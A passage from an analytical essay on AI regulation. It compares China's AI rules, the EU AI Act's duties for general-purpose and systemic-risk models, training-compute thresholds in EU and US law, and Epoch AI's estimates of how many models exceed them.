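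A company could still respond to a capability-based definition by removing the capability. It could delete a chatbot's memory after each conversation and argue that the bot can't keep up a relationship. Users looking for a companion would get a worse one, which the legislature might welcome. But a child could still spend five hours in a single conversation, and the argument would then be about whether an "interaction" is a whole conversation or one exchange within it.

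Widening the definition of a companion would not have dealt with the Grok images, though, because California's rules on companion chatbots protect the person using the bot, and the main victims were the people in the photographs. An image generator that can't hold a conversation could do the same damage. So far, products fall outside the law because legislators left them out, and there is no good evidence that companies have redesigned chatbots to avoid it.

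### China's successive rules

Chinese regulators have written separate rules for one kind of AI service after another. Their rules on recommendation algorithms, which select what people see in feeds and search results, took effect on 1 March 2022. Rules on "deep synthesis", meaning synthetic text, images, sound and video, followed on 10 January 2023, and rules on generative AI services on 15 August 2023. On 27 December 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, published draft rules for chatbots that imitate human personality and engage users emotionally.

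The Chinese rules overlap too much for this to be a case of a regulator chasing a capability from product to product. The rules on recommendation algorithms already covered algorithms that generate or synthesise content, and the rules on deep synthesis listed question-and-answer dialogue among their techniques. Regulators issued the deep synthesis rules on 25 November 2022, five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so their wording would have covered a similar Chinese service from its first day.

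Chinese regulators wrote the 2023 rules even though earlier rules already covered the new services, largely because the existing duties did not address all their concerns. The rules on generative AI, for example, added requirements for training data. China's sequence of rules mostly shows regulators adding duties to these services, so it is weak evidence that companies were escaping regulation by changing products. A single chatbot may have to satisfy several sets of rules at once. The rules also share some administrative systems, including a register in which providers of services that can influence public opinion must file details of their algorithms.

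The 2023 rules apply to generative services offered to the public in mainland China. They exempt organisations that develop or use the technology without offering it to that public, so a company could run a very capable model internally without being subject to these rules. The draft on human-like chatbots has a boundary problem more like California's, because people can form an attachment to a general assistant that its maker never presented as a friend. The draft would require a reminder to take a break after two hours of continuous use, which makes little sense for a programmer using the same model to fix code.

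China can regulate AI quickly because its agencies can issue rules without a new statute each time. Its generative AI rules took effect about eight and a half months after ChatGPT's release, while Britain will need at least 13 months just to put its regulations before Parliament. Britain has now moved partway towards China's arrangement by letting ministers amend the Online Safety Act through regulations. This somewhat reduces parliamentary scrutiny, since members can approve or reject the regulations but normally cannot amend them.

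Writing rules quickly is of limited use if the regulator starts late. In 2014, Microsoft launched XiaoIce, a chatbot that many Chinese users treated as a friend. China's draft rules for human-like chatbots came 11 years later.

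## How does the EU AI Act treat one model that appears in many products?

The AI Act places some duties on general-purpose models, whatever the provider builds with them, and others on each AI system, depending on what that system is for. If a company moves its model from a chatbot to a toy, the duties on the model stay the same, but the toy's duties replace the chatbot's. The European Commission's first draft had no duties on models, and lawmakers added them later.

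### A draft built on purposes

The Commission proposed the Act on 21 April 2021. *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) explains that the draft took its conformity assessment system from EU product safety law. Under product safety law, a manufacturer decides what a product is for, checks that it meets the requirements for such products, and then sells it. The draft placed similar requirements on AI companies, and whether a system counted as high-risk depended largely on its intended purpose.

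The concept of intended purpose suits a program that scores loan applicants. A general-purpose model can do that too, but it can also write poems and translate leases, and its provider may have no particular use in mind. CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's Intended Purpose Could Define Companies' EU Regulatory Burden* points out that the concept still fits ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot badly under the finished Act. The 2021 draft also had no separate duties for models. A regulator could have concluded that a system without a purpose has no high-risk purpose, so its provider owed none of the high-risk duties, or that a system fit for every purpose must meet the requirements for all of them, including uses its provider had not foreseen.

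In November 2021 the Slovenian government proposed exempting general-purpose AI systems from the Act. It was then chairing the Council of the EU, where national ministers negotiate laws. Its compromise text, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021), stated that a general-purpose AI system has no intended purpose and that selling or using one should not trigger any of the Act's requirements. According to Open Future's *Slovenian presidency proposal to exclude GPAI from scope* (2021), the exclusion would end once somebody combined the system with a high-risk application. The duties would then usually have fallen on a customer, who could neither inspect the training data nor retrain the model.

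### How models got into the Act

The French government, which held the Council presidency next, reversed course. Its May 2022 text (Council of the EU, 2022) defined a general-purpose AI system as one that its provider intends to perform generally applicable functions, such as recognising speech or answering questions. Providers would have to cooperate with the companies that built on their systems. The Council published its common position, which included rules for general-purpose systems, on 6 December 2022, six days after OpenAI released ChatGPT.

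The European Parliament adopted its own position in June 2023. According to *The Opaque Law of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), it introduced "foundation models" as a separate category with their own obligations, but kept the Council's rules on general-purpose systems. So the negotiators began with two overlapping schemes, one for systems and one for models. By autumn they were making progress on a graduated version, with stricter requirements for more powerful models.

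France, Germany and Italy then opposed any statutory regulation of foundation models in a joint paper, proposing "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" instead, according to Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023). Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for ‘mandatory self-regulation’ for foundation models* (2023) reported that no sanctions would apply at first. The joint paper's main argument, quoted by TechInformed, was that the Act "regulates the application of AI and not the technology as such".

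This was a fair description of the 2021 draft. The argument resembles Wang and colleagues' objection to model-level rules. Like that objection, it is persuasive about bias in hiring but weak as a case against a duty to protect a model from theft. The governments may also have had other reasons. Taylor Wessing (2023), a law firm, attributed the change of position to pressure from the three countries' AI companies and warned that it could endanger the whole Act.

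The Commission then offered a compromise that kept the tiers but weakened the duties, and talks continued on that basis. Parliament and Council reached a provisional agreement on 9 December 2023. *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (2024) describes the result as a parallel track for general-purpose AI beside the older classification of systems by risk. The track includes codes of practice, which companies can use to show that they meet binding duties. The three governments had wanted codes to replace such duties.

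### The layers and their dates

The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the amending act of July 2026, kept its layers, added a ban and moved several dates.

| Layer | What it covers | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Banned practices | Nine practices, including social scoring and emotion recognition at work | 2 February 2025, but 2 December 2026 for the new ban on sexual deepfakes and child abuse material |
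| High-risk uses | Listed uses, such as sorting CVs or scoring credit | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk products | AI in certain products already under EU safety law, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Transparency | Chatbots and AI-generated content, among others | 2 August 2026, but 2 December 2026 for marking content from systems already on the market |
| General-purpose models | The models themselves | 2 August 2025, but 2 August 2027 for models already on the market |

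A product can fall under several layers at once. The European Commission's *AI Act* counts nine banned practices, treating the new ban as one practice.

The new ban applies to systems, but it regulates them by capability and depends less on the provider's declared purpose than the high-risk rules do. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a company may not sell a system intended to make such images. It also may not sell one whose capabilities or design make them a foreseeable and reproducible result, unless the system has reasonable safeguards that reliably prevent this. The ban applies whether or not users can share the images, so it can cover standalone Grok as well as Grok on X.

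### What a model's provider must do

Article 53 applies to every provider of a general-purpose model. According to the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 53*, the provider must:

- write technical documentation of the model, covering how it trained and tested the model and the results of its evaluation, keep it up to date, and hand it over if the authorities ask;
- give companies that want to build the model into their own systems enough information to understand what it can and cannot do, and to meet their own duties under the Act;
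- adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, which includes detecting and respecting copyright owners' objections to the use of their work;
- publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the content it used for training, on a template from the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these models.

The model's provider must cooperate with the authorities. The exemption for open-source models removes only the duties to document the model and to inform companies building on it, so their providers must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content.

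Article 55 of the Act (text from the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*) adds four duties for providers of systemic-risk models. The Act presumes that a model belongs to this tier if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The provider must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model do harm. It must assess and reduce systemic risks at the EU level. It must track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay, along with possible remedies. It must also protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity.

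A provider can rely on a code of practice to show that it meets these duties. A provider that follows neither an approved code nor a European harmonised standard has to show the Commission that its own methods are adequate. A code carries less legal weight than a standard because following a standard creates a presumption that the provider complies. *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* confirms that following a code does not create this presumption.

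Most of this work concerns the model alone, and a company does not have to repeat it for each product. Risk assessment is an exception, because Article 55 covers risks from the "use" of a model as well as from its development. Recital 110 states that systemic risks increase with a model's capabilities and its reach, so a provider that puts its model into millions of toys has new risks to assess. Incident reporting also depends on products, because the Act defines a serious incident as one in which an AI system leads to a death, serious damage to someone's health or another listed harm. The provider can't report such incidents unless it knows something about what happens in the systems built on its model.

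### Why a new product does not end these duties

Article 3(63) defines a general-purpose AI model by what it can do. The model must be general enough to do many different kinds of work competently, "regardless of the way the model is placed on the market". The French draft of 2022 based the definition on what the provider intended, so a company might have argued that a model it now sold only inside a toy was no longer intended for general use. Under the final wording, the company's intentions are irrelevant because the model in the toy can still write code and translate leases.

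The duties also begin when a provider places the model on the market, which the Act defines as the first time anyone makes it available in the EU. That date stays the same if the provider adds a second product or closes the original one.

The Act's model duties also cover a company that never offers its model separately and sells only finished products containing it. Under Recital 97 of the Act, when a provider builds its own model into its own system and sells the system, the model still counts as placed on the market, and the model duties apply "in addition to those for AI systems". Under Recital 114, the extra duties for systemic-risk models apply whether the provider supplies the model separately or embeds it in a system or product.

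Recitals state the legislature's reasons and are not binding on their own, so a lawyer could still argue the point. I don't expect the argument to succeed, because the binding text of Article 3(68) already counts a company that integrates its own model as a "downstream provider", meaning someone who builds a system on a model.

A company can avoid the Act's model duties by changing the model, for example by training a small one that can do little besides tell bedtime stories.

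### From chatbot to recruitment tool to toy

A company that sells one systemic-risk model in a chatbot, a recruitment tool and a toy has the same duties under Articles 53 and 55 in all three cases. The duties on the product differ in each case, and the party responsible for them sometimes differs too.

| Product | Main duties on the system | Provider of the system | Supervisor of the system |
|---|---|---|---|
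| Chatbot | Transparency | The company | AI Office |
| Recruitment tool | High-risk use | The company | AI Office |
| Toy under the company's name | Transparency, perhaps high-risk product | The company | National authority |
| Toy under a toy maker's name | The same | The toy maker | National authority |
| Chatbot that a customer turns into a recruitment tool | High-risk use | The customer | Probably a national authority |

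The chatbot is a general-purpose AI system because it can serve many purposes. The company must make sure people know they are dealing with a machine, and must mark the text and pictures the chatbot generates in a way that software can detect. The bans also apply. The chatbot is not high-risk merely because an employer could paste CVs into it.

When the company builds the same model into a tool for ranking job applicants, it takes on the Act's high-risk duties. It needs risk and quality management systems, data that meets the Act's standards, technical documentation and a plan for monitoring the tool after sale. It must also assess the tool's conformity before selling it, but can do this itself because biometric systems are currently the only listed uses that may need an outside assessor. Employers that use the tool are deployers and have their own duties. The duty to disclose that a person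 is talking to a machine still applies if the tool interviews people, but not if it only reads applications. A tool that judged candidates' emotions from their faces would probably fall under the ban on emotion recognition at work.

These high-risk duties do not apply until 2 December 2027, and a tool already on the market by then is exempt until its design changes significantly. According to the recitals, one unit lawfully sold before the deadline also exempts later units of the same type and model, as long as the design stays the same. If public authorities are meant to use the tool, its provider and users must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A company therefore has a reason to launch a recruitment tool in November 2027 instead of January 2028. The advantage may be brief, since AI companies replace their models often and a new model could well count as a significant change. The model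 duties already apply, so they create no similar reason to launch early.

The toy is the least certain case. AI in a toy is high-risk only if it is a safety component or is itself the regulated product, and if toy law also requires an outside body to assess that product. The 2026 amendments narrowed this rule. AI used solely for purposes such as user assistance or convenience is no longer a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. An outside assessment that a toy needs only because of its radio connection doesn't make its AI high-risk either.

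It is unclear whether a toy's voice that chats with a child falls into the high-risk category. The voice sounds harmless, but if it told a child to swallow a battery, a parent would call that a failure that endangers health. The manufacturer might reply that the voice was for entertainment and had no safety function. DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union* reports that the Commission published draft guidelines on high-risk classification in May 2026. Toy makers will need the final version to make clear how such cases are classified.

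If the toy is high-risk, duties much like those on the recruitment tool apply from 2 August 2028, as part of the toy's ordinary safety assessment. The Commission may relax some of these duties where toy law already protects children equally well. If the toy is not high-risk, the company must still disclose that the voice is a machine, comply with toy law, and obey the Act's bans, including the ban on harmfully exploiting people's vulnerabilities.

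In that case, the model duties would be the heaviest the AI Act imposes on anyone involved with the toy. They require the company to test its model for systemic risks and protect it against theft. They do not require anyone to check whether a talking toy is good for a young child, unless the harm is large enough to count as systemic.

### When a customer changes the purpose

A customer can take on a provider's duties without having trained a model. *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) distinguishes between fine-tuners, who train a model further; integrators, who build it into a system; and deployers, who use the system. A customer's duties depend on which of these roles it takes on.

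A toy maker that builds the model into a toy and sells it under its own name is the provider of the resulting AI system. If the AI is a high-risk safety component, the Act expressly gives the toy maker the provider's duties. The company that trained the model still has duties under Articles 53 and 55, including explaining the model's abilities and limits to the toy maker.

A customer that trains the model further does not usually become a model provider. CMS's *General-purpose AI models* explains that, under the Commission's guidance, the customer takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original model. Very few customers could afford that much compute for a leading model.

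A company can easily become the provider of a high-risk system. If a recruitment agency buys a general chatbot and sets it up to rank applicants, it has changed the chatbot's intended purpose and becomes the provider under the European Commission's *Article 25*. The chatbot's maker stops being the provider of that system, but must still help the agency by supplying documentation, disclosing known limitations and failure modes, and giving it targeted access for testing.

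However, the maker owes none of this help if it has clearly prohibited customers from turning its chatbot into a high-risk system. One sentence in the terms of use could leave a small agency with all the duties of a high-risk provider and no right under this provision to the information it needs to meet them. This looks like the weakest point in the Act's division of responsibility. The maker can argue that it shouldn't have to support a use it has forbidden. That is reasonable if it enforces the prohibition, but less so if it willingly sells subscriptions to recruitment agencies.

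A customer that builds its own recruitment tool on the model is better placed, because the model's supplier must agree in writing what information and technical access it will provide. The 2026 amendments explicitly added AI models to the supplies covered by this requirement and made breaches of these cooperation duties punishable by fines.

Even so, the division assumes that regulators can tell who decided what a system is for. CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) finds that real supply chains are often far more complex and changeable than the Act's fixed roles. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) considers the Act arguably suitable for generative AI but more strained by autonomous agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. The same office agent might book a flight in the morning and, on an employee's instruction, shortlist job applicants in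 the afternoon, which is a high-risk use.

### Who supervises the products

During the 2023 negotiations, the Spanish government, then chairing the Council of the EU, proposed in a Council note that national authorities handle AI systems and a central AI Office handle the new rules for models. The Act as passed in 2024 made this division slightly less clear. Its original wording, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 75 Mutual Assistance, Market Surveillance and Control of General-Purpose AI Systems*, gave the AI Office "powers to monitor and supervise" a system if the same provider had developed both the system and its model, but did not make those powers exclusive.

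The 2026 amendments made the AI Office "exclusively competent" for such systems, according to the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 75*. The question was still open in April 2026, when a Council of the EU paper (2026) listed it among five topics on which the chair wanted governments to be flexible.

The AI Office's exclusive role extends to systems whose model comes from another company in the same corporate group. Otherwise, a group could put its model in one subsidiary and its chatbot in another, then argue that they had different providers. The role also covers AI within very large online platforms and search engines, whoever made the model. Grok on X and the standalone Grok app, which British law treated differently, would both come under the AI Office.

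The exceptions include systems related to products under EU safety law, critical infrastructure, the administration of justice, and certain systems that police, border authorities and financial institutions provide. Employers and other outside users of a system also stay under national supervision.

The company in the example therefore keeps the same supervisor when it moves from a chatbot to a recruitment tool. The AI Office can already demand the model's documentation and may know how the chatbot behaved, so it does not have to start from scratch. If the company moves into toys, a national authority supervises the toy while the AI Office continues to supervise the model. Supervision is split the same way when the company licenses its model to an independent firm. A national authority that cannot get information about the model while investigating a high-risk system can ask the AI Office,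 which must supply what it considers relevant within 30 days.

Because the AI Office's supervision is exclusive, a national authority also cannot intervene over the company's own chatbot, even if the AI Office is slow. The authority can send the AI Office a reasoned request, and the Office then has up to four months to say whether it will act.

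## How does the law define a class of capable models?

The AI Act reserves its heaviest model duties for general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. A company can hardly make that comparison while its model is still in training, so it starts with the amount of computation the training will take, which it can work out for itself. American laws on capable models also use training computation, but they set a higher threshold and do not tie it to a comparison with the most advanced models.

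### Why lawmakers count computation

A language model learns by predicting text. Developers break the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model predicts each token from those before it. The training software then adjusts the model's parameters to improve its predictions. "Loss" measures how bad the predictions are. Researchers have found that loss falls in a regular way as developers put more computation into training, and they call these regularities scaling laws.

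*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) links a model's loss to the case for regulation in several steps. Lower loss tends to go with greater capabilities, which can mean greater risk because people can misuse them and because more people come to rely on the model. The connection weakens at each step, and Heim and Koessler call compute a crude proxy for capability and an even cruder one for the risk of large-scale harm.

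They still prefer training compute to the alternatives for picking out models to scrutinize. Calculating it costs almost nothing, and a cloud company can check the figure without learning how the model works. Compute is also expensive, so a high threshold leaves out small developers. A company that cuts its compute to avoid the law will generally get a weaker model, at least if it keeps the same design and training method.

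The usual estimate for a language model is:

C = 6 × parameters × training tokens

C is the training compute in FLOP. To guess one token, the model performs about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations. (Some designs use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and then only that fraction counts.)

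Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 9 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the EU's threshold of 10^25. Training the same model on 17 trillion tokens takes 1.02 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above it. Any numerical threshold will separate some models that are nearly identical, and the extra two trillion tokens would be unlikely to turn a harmless model into a dangerous one.

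The European Commission also lets companies calculate training compute from their hardware, multiplying the number of chips by their speed and running time. In Heim and Koessler's example, one Nvidia A100, a chip designed for AI work, performs 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week at full speed. About 53,000 of them would reach 10^25 FLOP in a week. A real training run would need more, because chips in a large cluster spend part of their time waiting for data.

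It is less obvious which computation to count. After the main training run, called pre-training, developers usually fine-tune the model in smaller runs. Under Recital 111 of the AI Act, these runs count too, as does the computation used to generate artificial training data. The Commission excludes the computation used to generate artificial data that are publicly accessible. It also excludes the training of any other model that produced artificial data.

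Heim and Koessler would count only the computation used in pre-training, because that is what the scaling laws describe. In the cases they knew of, fine-tuning usually added about 1% and, with one small exception, never more than about 14%. But an extra 14% would put the 15-trillion-token model over the threshold, at 1.03 × 10^25. Developers have also put much more computation into the later stages since 2024, particularly to train models to reason, so a rule that ignored those stages would now leave out more computation.

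### The capability test and the presumption

The Act uses a much lower threshold to decide whether a model is general-purpose at all. Under the Commission's guidelines, a model counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. Developers use roughly this much compute to train a model with one billion parameters on a large data set. The threshold is only an indication, because a model above it may be too narrow to qualify and one below it may be general enough.

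According to the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 51*, a general-purpose model belongs in the systemic-risk tier if it has "high impact capabilities", which evaluators assess with appropriate technical tools, including benchmarks. It also belongs there if the Commission decides that it has equivalent capabilities or an equivalent impact.

The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP meets the capability test. The Commission does not expect providers of models below that threshold to notify it or meet the additional duties unless it has designated their model. This is narrower than a literal reading of the Act, which would automatically place any model that matched the most advanced ones in the tier. The Commission's approach is good for legal certainty, but it means the capability definition covers a model below the threshold only if the Commission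 designates it.

A provider has two weeks to notify the Commission once its model reaches the threshold or the provider knows that it will. It can send arguments against the classification with the notification, as the European Commission's *Article 52* explains. Pointing to safety measures generally doesn't help, because a model that refuses dangerous requests still has the underlying capabilities. The additional duties apply unless and until the Commission accepts the arguments.

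The Commission must consider the criteria in Annex XIII when deciding whether to designate a model that falls below the threshold. The text in Prighter's *Annex XIII* begins with the number of parameters, the quality or size of the data set, the training compute (or a substitute such as cost, time or energy) and the kinds of input and output the model handles. Later criteria cover test results, the model's autonomy and the tools it can use.

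The last criteria in the annex concern the model's reach. A model is presumed to have a high impact on the EU market if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it, and the Commission must also consider the number of registered end users. Reach alone does not decide whether a model is designated, but these criteria add distribution to a definition otherwise based on capability. A company could therefore strengthen the case for designating a moderately capable model by putting it into many popular products.

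A provider can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation, but only after six months and with new evidence.

### Has the Commission designated any model?

The Act requires the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models and keep it up to date, as Taylor Wessing notes. A circulating claim that the Commission designated three models in May 2026 looks unreliable. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), a press release issued shortly before enforcement began on 2 August, names no designated model. It also reports that the scientific panel, 60 independent experts whose alerts can prompt a designation, had only recently held its first meeting.

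The Commission had not made designation a priority either. *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (Bertuzzi, 2026) describes an internal document in which the criteria for designating models were among the items the Commission set aside for the year.

Models trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations enter the tier automatically, so it can include models even if none has been designated. In a statement in *AI Act Documents*, the experts who led the drafting of the EU's code of practice on safety and security gave OpenAI's o3 as an example of a model whose provider has the additional duties.

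### The American line

In October 2023 President Biden's Executive Order 14110 set a threshold of 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's. Developers of models above it had to notify the federal government of their training plans, describe how they protected the model's weights and share the results of adversarial tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the order set the threshold at 10^23, on the theory that a specialised model could be dangerous with far less computation. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but state legislators kept the 10^26 threshold.

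| Law | Line for the most capable models | How the line works | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Presumption that the provider can rebut | In force |
| Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 | Fixed trigger for reports | Revoked in January 2025 |
| California SB 1047 | 10^26 and more than $100 million in training cost | Fixed definition | Vetoed in September 2024 |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 | Fixed definition | In force since January 2026 |
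| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 | Fixed definition | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | 10^26 | Fixed definition | Enacted |

SB 1047 would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP at a cost of more than $100 million. As computation gets cheaper, a run of that size will eventually cost less than $100 million, and a rule with both conditions would then stop covering it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, objecting that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security when smaller models might be just as dangerous.

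The state laws then converged, according to Maldonado's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*. New York's RAISE Act originally had a $100 million cost condition too, and covered models that a developer had distilled, or trained to imitate a larger model. Amendments in March 2026 removed both provisions and adopted California's wording. Illinois and a bipartisan draft of a federal law use the same definition. California's SB 53 applies its strictest rules only to developers with at least $500 million in revenue, so the compute threshold alone does not determine which rules a developer must follow.

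Maldonado finds "no strong technical basis" for these definitions and points out that no model on the market had crossed 10^26 when the Biden administration chose that threshold. This fact is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a government that wants to learn about the next generation of models before their release has to choose a number that no current model has reached. The objection is stronger against the state laws, which adopted the number two years later, after companies had begun to exceed it.

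The difference between a presumption and a fixed definition matters more as a compute threshold ages. If a model above 10^25 operations is plainly ordinary by 2027, its European provider can argue this and ask to leave the tier. A developer above 10^26 operations in California has no such procedure and must wait for the legislature to change the law.

### Testing what a model can do

Instead of using compute as a proxy, a legislature could require tests of the capabilities it is worried about. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) propose using both. They would use compute as an initial filter, since a company knows it early, and then test the model against capability thresholds to determine whether the developer needs more safeguards before it continues training or releases the model. They would base both on a risk threshold, a limit on how likely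 and how severe a harm society is willing to accept.

Other industries have numerical limits on risk. In American aviation, the probability of a failure that prevents a plane from flying and landing safely should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators treat a risk of death to a member of the public above one in 10,000 per plant per year as unacceptable.

A regulator could use a risk threshold to set a capability threshold. Suppose it decides that a model may add no more than 1 in 10,000 to the yearly chance of a mass-casualty attack. Analysts estimate that 20 people a year attempt one, each with a one-in-a-million chance of success, so the yearly chance without the model is about 0.2 in 10,000. A model that multiplied each person's chance by six would raise this to 1.2 in 10,000, which is the most the regulator allows. The developer would then have to test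 whether its model helps people that much.

But if there are 100 attempts a year, a model that only doubled each person's chance of success would use up the whole allowance. Nobody knows the number of attempts or the chance of success well enough to choose between these answers. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds. They also warn that a strict limit on estimated risk would give companies an incentive to produce low estimates.

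The EU does something similar, using compute to decide which models enter the top tier and tests to help determine what their providers must do. Companies that sign the code's Safety and Security chapter agree to define "systemic risk tiers" for four dangers: cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control over AI, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Each company defines these tiers mainly by capability and in measurable terms, and must include at least one that its model has not reached. For cyberattacks, a tier might begin where a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-defended software without help. The company must then judge whether the risk is acceptable at the tier its model has reached.

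Each company writes these tiers itself, so they are not a legal capability threshold, and two companies could put the same ability in different tiers. Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that companies make consequential decisions about what "safe" means, which evaluation counts as conclusive and when to stop testing, and that nobody compels them to disclose these as decisions. Lena proposes a public classification of such choices, which would make them visible without requiring companies to choose in a particular way. That would help the AI Office compare companies, though the Office would still have to decide which choices were good enough.

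### Why a test score makes an awkward legal line

Part of the difficulty is that a developer can't test the finished model until training ends, but the law may need to apply earlier, for instance to protect the weights from theft during training. Heim and Koessler exclude capability tests as an initial filter for this reason, although they consider capability a better proxy for risk than compute.

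Test results also vary by chance. Suppose a law covers any model that solves at least half of 100 tasks drawn at random from a large collection. A model that could solve 52% of the whole collection would score below 50 on about 31% of such tests. If its developer could run the test three times and report the lowest score, the model would fall outside the law about two times in three. Using more tasks would reduce the error, and a regulator could set the number of attempts, but someone would have to write those rules and keep the tasks secret so that developers don't train on them.

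A low score can also result from poor testing. Models often perform better with more time, better instructions or additional software, so a legislature would have to specify how hard a company must look for abilities it would prefer not to find. Compute is easier to measure consistently, because two honest engineers who know a model's design and data will calculate nearly the same figure.

The AI Act's own test is also complicated because it compares a model with the most advanced ones. This keeps the test from going out of date, as a fixed score would, but makes it depend on results from competitors' models. The best of those models may be available only inside another company, so a provider trying to rebut the presumption cannot test them.

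The Commission has asked outside researchers to work on these problems. In October 2025 its Joint Research Centre released six external studies, including one that proposes a method for identifying high-impact capabilities and one on using a model's reach as a criterion. Maldonado wants the US Congress to go further and have the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation develop a definition based on dangerous capabilities and update it regularly. Such a definition could track risk much more closely than the 10^26 compute threshold does. But companies would probably still need a compute figure, or something equally easy to calculate, to know when to start testing.

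### How many models exceed each line?

Companies rarely publish their training compute, so most counts rely on outside estimates. The main source is Epoch AI, a non-profit research institute. As of June 2025, it had identified 33 publicly disclosed models at or above 10^25 FLOP, according to its *Data on AI Models*.

| Line | Number of models | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 10^23 | At least 324 | May 2025 |
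| 10^25 | 33, with 22 more that Epoch AI could not rule out | June 2025 |
| 10^26 | 2 of those 33 | June 2025 |
| 10^26 | About 30 (projection) | Start of 2027 |

The two figures of roughly 30 refer to different compute thresholds. The projection comes from Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), which extrapolates trends in spending, hardware and the number of models. Its pessimistic and optimistic scenarios put about 10 and 80 models above 10^26 FLOP at the start of 2027. By 2030 the range is 61 to 528, with a middle estimate of 235. These projections cover only models that Epoch AI considers notable.

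The two models above 10^26 in the June 2025 list were xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at 1.5 × 10^26, a figure Epoch AI labels speculative. The May report called Grok-3 the first model above that threshold, and the list added Claude Opus 4 soon afterwards. A later Epoch AI summary lists Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26, so at least three known models have probably crossed 10^26. The true numbers for both thresholds must now be higher, since the main count is well over a year old and the compute behind leading language models has been growing about fivefold a year.

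The count of 33 is also approximate. Eight of the models have no numerical compute estimate, and Epoch AI included them because of their performance and their developers' resources. Six others have estimates between 1.0 and 1.2 × 10^25, so a small error could mean they are actually below the threshold. One of these is Inflection-2.5, whose developer reported using 40% of GPT-4's compute. That would be 8.4 × 10^24, which is below the threshold, but Epoch AI raised its estimate to 10^25 because the model outperformed a predecessor trained with that much.

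When developers disclosed too little, Epoch AI often inferred compute from benchmark scores. On models whose compute was known, these estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For example, the Chinese model Qwen-2.5 72B used 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP, but the estimate was 1.5 × 10^25, which would have put it in the EU's top tier. Such errors matter less to the Commission than to outsiders, because the Commission can demand the actual figures. The count also includes models that may never have been on sale in the EU and so may have no duties under the Act.

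### Should the EU raise its line?

When EU negotiators agreed on the Act in December 2023, its threshold of 10^25 operations was between a fifth and a half of the compute used to train the leading models. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10^25 operations and Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra took 5.0 × 10^25. The threshold is now about a fiftieth of the compute used to train Grok 4. To restore its original position relative to the leading models, the Commission would have to raise it to between 1.0 × 10^26 and 2.4 × 10^26, which is at or above the American threshold.

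Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the thresholds when necessary for them to reflect the state of the art. It does this by delegated act, a regulation the Commission adopts itself unless Parliament or the Council objects. The Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) described the compute threshold as a way to single out the most advanced models and estimated that training a model at that level cost tens of millions of euros.

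France and Germany want a higher threshold to reduce the burden on local companies, according to Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*. Epoch AI's list puts Mistral Large, made by the French company Mistral, at 1.1 × 10^25 and its successor at 2.1 × 10^25, so tripling the threshold would have removed both from the tier. Bertuzzi reports that experts also favoured revising the threshold, including Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher who has long warned of the technology's dangers.

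Whether to raise or lower the compute threshold is harder to settle than the Act's wording suggests. Heim and Koessler note that better algorithms let developers build more capable models with less compute, which is a reason to lower it. But the same progress brings more companies with modest resources above the threshold, and experience may show that models at that level pose little risk. Regulators would then be spending time on models that don't need it, which is a reason to raise the threshold.

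How the threshold should change over time depends on the tier's purpose. If the tier exists to monitor the most advanced models, the threshold should rise as they improve. If it exists because certain abilities are dangerous, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, a model with those abilities does not become safer when a competitor releases a better one. The threshold should then fall as training becomes more efficient, unless society has become better at defending itself. The Act mixes these purposes. It defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, which supports the first, but the additional duties concern risks that can remain after more advanced models appear.

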